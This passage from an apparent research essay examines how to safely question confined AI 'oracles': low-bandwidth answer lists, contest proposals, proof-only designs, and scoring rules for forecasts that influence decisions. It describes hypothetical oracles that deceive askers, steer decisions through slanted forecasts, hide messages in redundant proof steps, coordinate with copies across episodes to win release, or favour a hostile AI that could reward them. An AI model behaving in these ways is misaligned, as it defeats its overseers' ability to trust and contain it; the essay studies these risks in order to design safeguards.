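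The foundation could instead measure the effect of naming a project. In some rounds, it would draw a project at random and tell everyone that the oracle had chosen it, and in others it would fund a random project without comment. A rise in the success rate from 50% to 90% would show up reliably after about 20 rounds of each kind, while a rise from 50% to 62% would take about 270. So the effects most likely to change the top answer also take the fewest rounds to detect. However, the foundation would have to lie to its staff. The test also measures an average over many projects, so it could miss a single project whose unusually strong reaction is enough to change the top answer.

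Keeping the recommendation secret is more reliable than measuring its effect. The foundation could fund the oracle's choice alongside several others and tell neither the teams nor the judges which one the oracle chose. This would prevent the publicity that raised B to 0.90.

### Scoring an answer that is neither true nor false

An answer like "Project 17" is neither true nor false, so the foundation can't check it against a fact. In *Contest*, Armstrong proposes funding both the recommended team and a second team chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle if people judge after a year that the recommended team did better. A variant rewards the oracle according to the difference between the two teams' scores.

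These two rewards can favour different projects. Suppose a typical random project scores 5, a steady project always scores 6, and a risky one scores 50 20% of the time and 0 otherwise. If the oracle earns a reward for winning, it will name the steady project, which always wins. If it earns the difference in scores, it will name the risky project, which earns it 5 on average, compared with 1 for the steady project. A foundation that hopes for rare breakthroughs should therefore reward the difference.

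The oracle can't influence which project the random draw selects, so subtracting that project's score does not normally change the best recommendation. The subtraction cancels whatever affects both projects alike, such as a generous panel of judges. The average difference also shows whether the advice is worth having, since a difference near zero means that a random draw would have done as well. However, the foundation must fund a second grant each time. If the two projects compete, the oracle could also gain by naming one that takes staff from the other.

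If the foundation also asks for a forecast and rewards the oracle for its accuracy, the oracle may have a reason to recommend a worse project, as Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules*. Suppose the best project could end in any of four equally likely ways, while another is certain to fail. Under one version of the quadratic score, an honest forecast scores 1/4 on average for the best project and 1 for the project that will fail. An oracle that wants a high score will therefore recommend the project that will fail.

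If a rule never gives the adviser a reason to recommend a worse option, the only forecast about the outcome it can strictly reward is the recommended option's expected value to the asker. It can't also reward an honest report of how uncertain the result is. The simplest rule that works gives the adviser a fixed share of the result, as a firm might pay a consultant in its own stock. An asker who requests only a recommendation can also always follow it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, found that rewarding honest forecasts for every possible action instead requires the asker to choose at random, with some chance of taking each action.

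### The entries that won the prize

According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, two entrants shared the $350 prize for the best question to a low-bandwidth oracle. Wei Dai proposed a way of predicting crime, and William_S proposed a way of criticising plans.

In "Plan Criticism", people start with a plan for building a safe AI and list lines of thought about what might be wrong with it. The oracle picks one, a random draw picks another, and people spend a fixed period thinking about both. The oracle earns its reward if they find its pick more useful than the random one. They are to rate a line of thought very highly if it reveals a fatal mistake. The listed lines of thought are unlikely to be dangerous, because people wrote all of them and could have pursued any of them without the oracle.

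With a fixed list of answers, the oracle can't point to a flaw that nobody thought to list. A comment posted after the contest closed suggested letting the oracle highlight lines in the plan and up to three paragraphs from a huge collection of earlier writing, in the hope that the new problem resembles an old one. This is a much more powerful question. If the collection has a million paragraphs, a choice of three carries about 57 bits, and nobody can check all the combinations in advance.

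In his entry, "Pre-Crime 2", Wei Dai proposed asking an oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that somebody is committing or planning. The permitted answers combine a location on Earth with a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators would search there, then search more intrusively if they found enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to the seriousness of the crime. Wei Dai described the result as a minimally intrusive police state, perhaps for preventing catastrophes that threaten humanity's survival.

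The list of permitted answers to this question is long, with about 120 billion entries (37 bits) if the world's land is divided into 100-metre squares with eight places to look in each. The rigid format still offers some protection, because a location leaves no room for an argument or a threat. But nobody can consider in advance what would follow from searching each place, and one of them might be a military headquarters in the middle of a crisis.

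Another entry, "Consequentialist", is more general. People list several courses of action, the oracle picks the one with the best consequences, and they carry it out. A group of judges later rates the consequences and rewards the oracle accordingly. Another contestant described how this could fail. If a hostile AI system were about to emerge and one of the listed actions would stop it, the oracle might recommend a different action, because the hostile system could take control and give the oracle the maximum reward. The oracle could cause this harm even if every action on the list looked harmless.

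### Judges whom the choice has influenced

A project can earn a high score by being good or by impressing its judges. A contest entry similar to "Plan Criticism" would select for apparent insight instead of actual insight, as its author conceded. Someone who replied agreed that this would remain a problem until somebody could measure actual insight.

Judges may favour a project just because they know the oracle chose it. The contest entry "Overlooked Comment" asks the oracle for the most underrated comment on a forum, then hides its choice from the judges by mixing it with a few random comments. The oracle's reward is the gap between the judges' average score for the chosen comment and the score the forum's users had given it.

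Another entry has the oracle rank a million possible experiments. A program draws three at random, and people carry these out and have experts rank them before learning anything about the oracle's ranking. The oracle earns a reward if it ranked the three in the same order as the experts. People could even perform the experiments before turning the oracle on, which removes any doubt about whether they would carry them out. Afterwards, the program reveals the oracle's ten highest-ranked experiments in random order. Choosing ten experiments from a million conveys about 178 bits, so this is no longer a low-bandwidth answer. The asker should at least make sure the oracle's episode has ended before anyone reads the list.

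Hiding the oracle's choice doesn't help if the chosen work itself sways the judges. A project that produces striking demonstrations may get a better score than one that quietly rules out a dangerous design. A project on how to evaluate research might even persuade the judges to adopt standards that favor it.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes the judges make. Suppose the true values of the 32 projects and the judges' errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. An oracle that predicts the judges' ratings perfectly will choose a project rated about 2.9 points above the average. About half of that is error, so the project's true value is about 1.5 points above the average, compared with 2.1 for a choice based on true value alone. The foundation loses some of the benefit but still does much better than with a random choice. But if one worthless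 project could fascinate the judges enough to earn 20 points, the oracle would pick it every time.

The foundation can reduce the danger by writing down its criteria before it asks and by using judges who have had no contact with the projects. Waiting five years before judging makes it easier to tell a real advance from a fashionable one, but it also gives the chosen project more time to shape the judges' opinions.

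### Safe answers that combine into an unsafe one

Suppose an asker trusts any message of up to five bits and has a question with 1,024 possible answers. The asker might split the question in half and put each half to a different oracle, with 32 permitted answers each. The two replies together form one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, none of which the asker has checked as a whole.

For example, a bank could ask one oracle which of 32 rooms should house its backup computers, and another which of 32 machines should go for repair this month. "The basement" is a sensible answer to the first question, and "the basement's flood pump" is a sensible answer to the second. But if the bank followed both, a flood while the pump was away could destroy the bank's records.

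Armstrong and O'Rourke worry that the two oracles might do this deliberately, each supplying half of a message that gets them both released. Forbidding the oracles to communicate may not be enough, since similar systems might settle on the same plan independently. The remedy is to check the first oracle's answer, reward it and shut it down before asking the second question.

Asking a question in stages works only if people can check the first answer by itself. Suppose a program has a fault in one of its 1,024 files, which are sorted into 32 folders of 32 files each. The first question asks which folder contains the fault. Engineers can test the answer by restoring last month's version of that folder and seeing whether the fault disappears. They then close the episode and ask which of the folder's 32 files contains the fault. This approach would not work for a safe's combination, because nobody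 can test the first half without the second.

Checking also limits the oracle's choice of answers. If only one folder would pass the test, the oracle can get its reward only by naming that folder, and the answer carries no message of the oracle's own. If eight folders would pass, the oracle can still choose among them and use that choice to send three bits of information.

All this fails if the oracle maximizes its reward across episodes. Suppose the foundation will ask its question again next year. Naming A now earns 0.65 and naming B earns 0.62, so an oracle that maximizes only this year's reward names A. But if funding B now would raise the best score available next year from 0.65 to 0.90, an oracle that adds up its rewards gets 1.30 by starting with A and 1.52 by starting with B, so it gives the worse answer now. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* therefore requires that people reset the oracle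 perfectly between questions and that the oracle not share a lasting goal with its copies.

A daily choice among 32 answers also adds up to 1,825 bits in a year, enough for about 228 characters of ordinary text. One contest entry limits the oracle to skewing a random draw by a fixed number of bits. Its author considered what would happen if people kept repeating the question with a looser limit until the oracle managed to answer. The author warned that this would be disastrous if the oracle could cooperate with itself across episodes, because it would use each bit to get people to grant it another.

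## Questions whose answers can be checked

People check a low-bandwidth oracle's permitted answers before the oracle chooses one. With some questions they can check the answer afterwards instead, because a correct answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Someone who has forgotten a password may never work it out, but they can tell at once whether a guess is right by typing it in.

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an imaginary genie that answers only questions whose answers people can check. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". Aaronson uses the term more loosely. His genie points to ordinary evidence that settles the matter for every competent person who examines it, so nobody has to trust the genie. It may use at most 1,000 characters of plain English. He would ask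 it where the remains of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 are, where to find intact dinosaur DNA, and how to resolve a famous open problem in mathematics, in enough detail for experts to fill in the rest. If the genie lied about the aircraft, the searchers would discover the lie after a wasted expedition.

Readers of the post noticed that the answers to some of these questions are harder to check than they look. Aaronson also wanted to know the location of the Ark of the Covenant, and one reader asked how anybody would verify that a box in the ground was the Ark. Another example is the Collatz conjecture. Under this conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The genie might name a number that never reaches 1, but Aaronson pointed out that confirming this could take an inordinately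 long time.

### How much of the answer people read

Suppose an asker wants to know whether 1,105 is the sum of two positive square numbers. The oracle can answer "4 and 33", and a short program can confirm that 16 + 1,089 = 1,105. Finding a pair could be extremely hard for a number hundreds of digits long, but checking one would still take a fraction of a second. 1,105 has four correct pairs (4 and 33, 9 and 32, 12 and 31, and 23 and 24), so the oracle's choice of pair can convey information to anyone who sees it.

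| Who sees the pair | What people learn | What the oracle can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Only programs, which check it and use it | Nothing, except through what the programs do with it | Which of the four pairs the programs use, or none |
| Only the checking program, which prints "proved" or "not proved" | Whether the oracle supplied a correct pair | Whether to supply one |
| People, once a program has checked it | The pair itself | Any of the four pairs, or none (2.3 bits) |

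An entrant in *Contest* proposed using an oracle to recover forgotten bitcoin wallet passwords without anyone reading its answers. The oracle would get a wallet's address and guess the password, a program would paste the guess into the wallet, and the owner would pay a share of the money. The entrant conceded that the oracle might need risky access to the whole internet to guess how an owner thinks. The program must also be secure, because an answer could exploit a flaw in it.

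If people read only the verdict, the oracle can't fake a "proved", but it can cause a "not proved" by withholding a correct pair. Aaronson treats his genie's silence as informative because the genie would have produced the evidence if there were any. An ordinary oracle's silence is much less informative. No pair exists for 1,103, so the verdict will be "not proved", but an oracle that withholds its pair for 1,105 gets the same verdict. The asker can reduce the ambiguity by also requesting a proof of the opposite claim. For 1,103 this proof takes one line, because the number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 and no sum of two squares does.

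For harder statements, both requests may fail. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know* explains that a machine that could always tell whether a statement has a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, could also tell whether any computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do that. So "not proved" means only that the oracle didn't supply a proof in the time it had.

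### The proof-only oracle

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the verdict-only design through a dialogue in which Alice keeps restricting an oracle to make it safe and Bob keeps finding flaws. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation and cuts its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even a few bits of policy advice could steer the world towards a hostile AI. Finally, she has the oracle use the usual axioms of set theory to prove theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the oracle. Bob agrees that this might work.

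His remaining complaint is that the system is useless for the problem they care about. It could advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but he thinks it would have saved MIRI, Yudkowsky's AI safety research institute, a week or a month in total, because most of the work there is thinking up theorems, not proving them. Alice suggests letting the oracle propose theorems too. Bob then worries that it would propose a framework for building AI with a trap nobody notices. Much of the design's safety therefore comes from people fixing the theorem in advance, so the oracle can't choose the subject.

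*pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* proposes using interactive proofs to get more out of a confined oracle. In an interactive proof, the checker questions the prover instead of reading a finished proof. Suppose a prover claims that two balls differ in colour, and the checker is colour-blind. The checker hides the balls, swaps them or not at random, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover that can't tell the balls apart guesses right half the time, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million. More elaborate versions can establish mathematical claims for which nobody knows a short written proof, and people still need to see only the checker's verdict.

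*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* responds to the objection that an AI that outputs only machine-readable proofs would be useless by suggesting that it could help make money. Its author had earlier proposed using an oracle to earn $100 billion or more, then spending it on an international organisation that would monitor dangerous AI research and persuade people to stop. The author expects this plan to carry over to some extent to a proof-only AI, and called it "stupid" to invite better ones. The proofs would help earn the money but wouldn't help with the persuasion or the politics.

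### Pointing experts to a bug

The contest entry "Bug Finder" applies the idea to software. The oracle names a place in a program and a type of bug, such as "buffer overflow", "off by one" or "other". Experts look there for that type of bug, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find.

With a million lines of code and four types of bug, the oracle has four million permitted answers, so its answer carries about 22 bits. One reply in the contest suggested using existing software that estimates where faults are likely to be. If this narrowed the search to 1,000 lines, the answer would carry 12 bits. The experts' inspection restricts the oracle further, as in the staged search for a faulty file, because the highest reward goes to the worst bug they can confirm. The oracle therefore has far less room to pursue other goals than it would if it were recommending a project to fund.

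However, the reward depends on what the experts can recognise. A subtle weakness in an encryption routine may be the most dangerous bug in the program, but the oracle earns nothing for naming it if the experts inspect the code and see nothing wrong. Their inspection can confirm that a bug is real, but not that it is the worst one in the program. As the entry acknowledges, the oracle's owner could also use it to attack other people's software as well as to repair their own.

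### What a correct answer can still carry

Another entrant in the contest assumed that a valid proof in a formal language could contain no hidden message. Armstrong replied that he could easily write one with a hidden message by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. The oracle can already convey two bits by choosing among the four pairs for 1,105. A long proof may have 10,000 places where either of two steps would work, and those choices could encode about 1,250 characters of text. A human reader might never notice the message, but an accomplice or another AI system could decode it.

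One remedy is for the asker to specify which correct answer will be accepted, such as the pair with the smallest possible number in it. The program then confirms that 1,104, 1,101 and 1,096 aren't squares, accepts "4 and 33", and rejects the other three pairs. The oracle can no longer choose among correct answers, though it can still stay silent.

One contestant proposed accepting only the shortest proof. The oracle would have to convince an ordinary checking program that no shorter proof exists, and people would never see its argument for that. Since several proofs may tie for shortest, another contestant wanted a fixed ordering, like that of a dictionary, and would require the oracle to give whichever proof comes first. This contestant wasn't sure that any ordering could exclude every way of encoding a message, but hoped to make the encoding too convoluted for people to decode.

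Checking that a proof is the shortest takes much more computation than checking three numbers. For a 1,000-symbol proof in a language with 50 symbols, there are more than 10^1,697 shorter strings, and mathematicians know no general shortcut for showing that none of them is a proof. An asker who insists on the shortest proof will probably have to reject many good ones because the oracle can't show that they are the shortest. The shortest proof may also be nearly unreadable, because the extra lemmas that could hide a message often make a proof intelligible. A more modest precaution is to have ordinary software delete comments and unused lemmas and give every variable a standard name, which removes only the easiest places to hide a message.

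An entrant suggested training a random number of oracles from different starting points and showing people a proof only if all the outputs matched. But honest oracles might find different correct proofs, and the program would then discard them all. A commenter also doubted that dishonest oracles would disagree, since there might be a single way to lie that benefits them most.

Even a canonical answer can be a hazardous truth. One of Aaronson's readers proposed asking the genie for a certain person's credit card number and e-mail passwords, which would fit easily into 1,000 characters and are simple to verify. A bare verdict can also do harm. If the verdict is "proved" for a theorem that somebody can break a widely used cipher in under a trillion steps, thieves learn that the attack is worth looking for.

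The checker may also confirm something other than what the asker meant. Suppose a builder wants to know whether 49 square tiles can cover two square floors with none left over, and someone translates this as "there are natural numbers a and b such that a² + b² = 49". The oracle answers "0 and 7", and the checker accepts it because Lean, the proof language that many AI systems now use, counts zero as a natural number. The builder sees only that the statement was proved, though the proof doesn't show that the tiles can cover two floors. An oracle rewarded by the checker gets the same reward for this trivial proof as for a deep one. The builder could have caught the mistake by reading the two numbers, so an asker who reads only the verdict has to word the theorem especially carefully.

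### Machine-produced mathematics in 2026

When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems in February, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". Its later release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, came with Lean proofs. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then wrote the manuscripts with help from the same model, which afterwards translated the arguments into Lean.

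noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes what this leaves for a human to do. The files list twelve main results with their formal statements, so somebody who wants to check the translation can read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Anyone can rerun the checks. But the files gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, all from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that the company will publish more Lean proofs as it obtains them.

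A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, for reasons that included problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

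About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. A computer can confirm that the formal statements of these results follow from the axioms, and it would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign. Lean's timeline for 2026 includes the launch of a public benchmark of independent proof checkers, which should make faulty checkers easier to catch. These checks don't establish that a formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, or that the result is new or important.

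Expert readers have to check the remaining results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the work to be right or repairable. He also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. The article also mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. According to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, a committee that advises AI companies on such releases called this one the beginning of human understanding of the work, not its completion.

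OpenAI could have published only the formal statements, each marked "proved", which would have given the model far less room to convey anything else. But mathematicians would have lost the arguments, which contain most of what they could learn from the release. Some also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because a few were very specific or contrary to expert opinion. According to Infobae, OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about this. If the model did pose some of the problems, the release lacked a safeguard in Yudkowsky's design, where people choose every theorem.

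### Questions without a cheap check

Answers to most policy questions can't be checked the way a Lean proof can. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz considered asking the genie for a plan to solve climate change that people would expect to work. Many plans that sound good would fail, and an adversarial oracle could choose one of those. He thought the asker might then ask whether any argument would convince people that the plan was really bad. This helps if people are convinced only by good arguments, but a persuasive oracle could persuade them to reject a sound plan or accept a bad one.

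*Provably safe systems* (2023) is more optimistic. It argues that people can build precise formal models of physical, digital and social systems, and require an AI system to prove that its recommended actions are safe. The proof is easy to check, whatever the aims of the system that wrote it. This works well where the formal model is reliable. Engineers might accept a proof that a flood barrier withstands a three-metre surge but still disagree about whether a surge could reach four metres. With a tax reform, almost all the disagreement is about how people will respond, and any proof would have to rest on an assumption about that.

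Experiments can sometimes replace proofs. One contestant wanted to know which molecules bind to orphan receptors, which are cell proteins whose natural binding partners nobody has identified. A laboratory can test a suggested molecule directly. A medical treatment needs a trial, which may take years. A national strategy on AI may have no useful test, because a country can follow only one strategy at a time and can't observe what another would have done.

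Answers to safety research questions can be partly checked. An oracle could prove that a training method never produces a system with a certain formally defined property, and a program could check every step of the proof. Researchers would still have to judge for themselves whether a system without that property is safe.

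## Questions that take the reader's response into account

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Someone who wants to know what will happen when people do read it can build the readers' response into the question. One way is to ask for a conditional forecast for each possible response, such as "What will happen if we do A, and what will happen if we do B?" Boeken and colleagues mention an existing example: projections of average global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. Another way is to ask for a single answer that will still be true once people have read it.

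### Putting the response into the question

In the Covid example, no single forecast can be right, because officials prevent a predicted wave with social distancing, and a wave comes if the oracle predicts none. Boeken and colleagues show that two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can both be right even though they influence what the officials do. Suppose the oracle reports that a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The officials compare the two forecasts and impose distancing, and no wave comes, as the oracle predicted. The forecast without distancing is also correct, since a wave would have come if the officials had done nothing.

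This works because the forecast can affect infections only through the officials' decision. Once the question fixes that decision, the forecast has no influence left. Let F be the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome. The question has a fixed target if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that somebody has set the forecast to F. In words, the chance of a wave given distancing is the same whatever the oracle said. Boeken and colleagues also prove a converse. If an asker knows only which things influence which others, they can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if fixing the action blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

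A forecast can also affect infections in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, people may read it and stay at home whatever the officials decide. The condition "if there is no distancing order" then doesn't hold the response constant, because a frightening forecast still leads to fewer infections than a mild one. The asker can solve this by specifying the public's behaviour too, as in "if there is no order and people go out as usual".

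A hidden cause that affects both the action and the outcome creates a subtler problem. Suppose the officials also see hospital reports, which are alarming half the time. With distancing, the chance of a wave is 40% when the reports are alarming and 10% when they aren't. After a gloomy forecast, the officials impose distancing whatever the reports say, so a wave follows distancing 25% of the time. After a reassuring forecast, they impose it only if the reports are alarming, so a wave follows distancing 40% of the time. The chance of a wave given distancing therefore depends on the forecast, even though the forecast acts only through the officials. An asker who knows about the hospital reports can solve this by adding them to the conditions.

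The options also have to be specific. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a professor who asks about lunch at each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecast that they won't enjoy a certain restaurant could come true by leading them to order something cheap there. More detail means more options, but the professor can narrow them in stages by choosing a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish. If each step halves the number of options, ten steps are enough to choose one from 1,024.

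### The forecasts that nobody tests

The officials never find out what would have happened without distancing, so nobody can score that half of the answer. An oracle can therefore say anything about the actions people don't take, and it can use those forecasts to influence which action they do take.

Suppose a company can launch a product with a bold campaign that has a 50% chance of success or a cautious one that has a 25% chance. It runs the campaign with the higher forecast and gives the oracle a quadratic score for that campaign only. If the oracle honestly reports 50% and 25%, the company runs the bold campaign and the expected score is −0.25. If the oracle reports 20% and 25% instead, the company runs the cautious campaign. That campaign's result is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.1875.

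The probabilities in this example come from Othman and Sandholm (2010), who studied how to reward an expert whose forecasts determine a decision. The lie halves the company's chance of success, and the company can never detect it from its records, because cautious campaigns succeed 25% of the time, as the oracle predicted, and nobody runs a bold one. With two options and the quadratic score, an oracle gains by understating the better option's chance of success whenever the two chances add up to less than 100%. If they were 90% and 25%, the better campaign would also be the more predictable one, and the oracle would score best by answering honestly.

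The epidemic example isn't safe either. Suppose the oracle answers that a wave is certain with or without distancing. The officials see no point in distancing, so they don't impose it, and the wave comes. The oracle gets a perfect score, as it would have for the honest pair.

Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule gives a forecaster the right incentives when the asker takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its writer doesn't have to say which outcome they prefer. Othman and Sandholm also construct an asymmetric rule that works, but its scoring has to include the asker's preferences.

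Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for cases where the asker might choose in almost any way. The oracle may then gain by giving a false forecast even for the action people take. For example, a board might choose a cheap project if it has at least a 20% chance of success, and otherwise an expensive one with a 50% chance. The cheap project's real chance is 10%. An honest report leads the board to choose the expensive project and gives the oracle an expected score of −0.25. If the oracle instead claims 20% for the cheap project, the board chooses it and the expected score rises to −0.10, even though the forecast is double the true chance. People could at least detect this lie from the records of many such projects.

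### Scoring that removes the reason to steer

An asker can give every action some chance of being tried, as Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, propose for markets in which experts forecast the effects of several actions before somebody picks one. The company might run the campaign with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time. It then divides the oracle's score by the chance it had given to the campaign it ran, so a score for the unlikely campaign counts a hundredfold. If S₁ and S₂ are the average scores for the two campaigns, the oracle expects

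0.99 × S₁/0.99 + 0.01 × S₂/0.01 = S₁ + S₂.

This sum is the same whichever campaign the company favours, so the oracle can't gain by changing the company's mind.

Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know the exact probability that they will choose each action. Very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. *Decision Markets* and its successors also assume that the expert cares about the decision only because of the score. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), the method can't be used if the forecaster has a stake of its own in what people decide.

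The company can avoid choosing at random by rewarding the oracle for results, for instance with one point if the product succeeds and none if it fails. Steering the company towards the cautious campaign would then halve the oracle's expected points. The company can therefore trust the oracle's ranking of the campaigns, but not its probabilities. The oracle could report 99% and 1% and expect as many points as with the honest numbers, since the company runs the bold campaign in both cases.

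Boeken and colleagues fix this with a small bonus for accuracy about the chosen action. If the company knows that the expected results of any two actions differ by more than Δ, it can add a proper score that lies between 0 and Δ. The bonus is too small to make a worse action worthwhile, but the oracle scores best by reporting its honest estimate. Such a gap is plausible when the choice is about a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. If the options are nearly equal and the forecast covers many possible outcomes, the oracle may again prefer the action that is easier to predict.

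Rewarding the oracle for results requires the company to write down what it wants, which is easy for a product launch but much harder for a national policy. Such rewards also give the oracle a direct interest in what happens in the world, which the other designs try hard to avoid. Hudson points out that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or whether they can report it honestly. An oracle with enough influence could get more reward by causing such a change than by giving good advice.

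Boeken and colleagues also describe a way to reward accuracy without rewarding predictability. Since the oracle steers people only to reduce the remaining uncertainty, they propose to leave that part of the quadratic loss out and estimate the squared error by itself. Suppose the forecast f applies to n similar cases, and the event happens in a fraction p̂ of them. The estimate for that group is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

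The second term corrects for random variation in p̂. A single estimate of the squared error can be far off, or even negative, but on average it equals the true value. The oracle maximises its expected score, so this is enough to give it an incentive to answer honestly, even if n is only 2.

This method also works for ordinary forecasts that influence their own outcome. For the event with the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast, the usual quadratic loss favours the false forecast of 0 over the self-consistent forecast of 0.4. If the loss counts only the squared difference between the forecast and the resulting probability, it is 0.04 for the forecast of 0 and 0 for the forecast of 0.4, so the honest forecast has the lowest loss.

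The asker needs several cases in which people respond to the same forecast. A hospital may have hundreds of similar patients, but a government faces a particular epidemic only once. The oracle also no longer gains from misreporting the campaign that nobody runs, but it doesn't lose anything by doing so. In the launch example, reporting 50% and 25% has an expected loss of zero, and so does reporting 20% and 25%.

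### Oracles that compete with each other

Hudson's own remedy uses two or more oracles. Each one gives a forecast for every action, and its reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. If one oracle steers the company toward a campaign that is easy to predict, the other oracles' scores rise too, so it gains nothing from the easier task.

Suppose there are two oracles, and the company uses the more favourable forecast for each campaign. If both oracles forecast a 20% chance for the bold campaign, either can do better by reporting the true 50%. The company then runs the bold campaign, and the oracle that reports 50% beats its rival by (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09 on average. Overstatement also fails, because if one oracle forecasts an 80% chance for the cautious campaign, the company runs it, and a rival that reports the true 25% wins by (0.8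 − 0.25)², or about 0.30.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (a situation where no oracle can gain by changing only its own report), the company takes its best action and all the oracles are honest about that action. They may still be wrong about the other actions, although a rival could exploit a very large lie. A company that wants honest forecasts for several acceptable actions can choose among them at random. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, it never has to give a catastrophic action any chance of being chosen. The step-by-step search through a long list of options keeps the same incentives. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can do all this, so developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

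The following table gives the oracle's expected score for three reports about the bold and the cautious campaign. The accuracy bonus is at most 0.2, and the rival is honest.

| How the company scores the oracle | Reports 50% and 25% (honest) | Reports 20% and 25% | Reports 99% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic score for the campaign it runs | −0.25 | −0.19 | −0.49 |
| Random choice with reweighted scores | −0.44 | −0.53 | −0.74 |
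| One point for success | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One point for success plus an accuracy bonus | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Minus the estimated squared error | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Quadratic score minus the rival's | 0 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

A report of 50% and 1% would do as well as the honest report in every row except the one with random choice, because in the other rows nobody would test the second number. This matters little to a company that only wants to pick the better campaign, but more to one that also wants to know how much worse the other campaign would have been.

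Hudson tried the competitive method on small neural networks in an artificial task with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The training took into account how each forecast would change the decision-maker's choice, so it rewarded the networks for steering that choice. Networks with ordinary training became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive training, accuracy across all eight actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer and made each compete against a slightly altered version of itself. This reduced the steering faster than ordinary training in which forecasts no longer affected the choice.

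A task this small provides little evidence about an oracle that understands its readers, and the proofs assume that every oracle knows the true probabilities. The competition is also zero-sum only in the rewards the designers give. If an oracle values its release more than any score, as in the worst-case model, two oracles that could both get out would share an interest in doing so.

### An answer that is still true after people read it

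A conditional forecast needs a list of possible responses, and sometimes nobody can write that list. For example, thousands of savers may each react differently to a forecast of a bank run. The asker can instead request a single probability that will still be right after publication.

Bengio and colleagues have their predictor treat a released answer as an intervention, something that happens to the world from outside. The alternative would be to treat it as evidence. A predictor that did so might conclude from a published 90% chance of a run that the bank's accounts must be in a terrible state, because otherwise the oracle would have published a lower number. As an intervention, the announcement can change what savers do next week, but it can't change last year's accounts, and the predictor learns nothing about them from it. The predictor can then estimate the probability of a run after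 any announcement q, whether or not anyone makes it. An answer q passes the test for self-consistency if

q = Q(run | do(release q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. The predictor itself doesn't have to find such a q. Its job is to estimate the right-hand side, and separate code searches for a value that makes the two sides equal.

For the event with the reaction function g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the code finds only one answer, 0.4. In the bank-run example, it finds 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues require the code to choose among such answers by explicit criteria that people can audit, and they allow a lower predicted probability of harm as one criterion. Under that criterion, the code publishes 10% if the designers have defined a bank run as the harm. When no answer passes the test, the code can release the one that comes closest. In the epidemic example, the closest answer is 50%,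 but a wave is certain once that number is published, so even the best single number is wrong by 50 percentage points.

If the predictor's training is consequence-invariant, as the design requires, it has no reason to favour any of the three answers about the bank. Whoever writes the rule for choosing among them still influences the savers, though, if only by deciding that a calm public is better than a panicked one. Few people would object to that. But if the question were about an election, and each of two self-consistent forecasts would help a different candidate win, no definition of harm would settle the choice neutrally, and people might well object.

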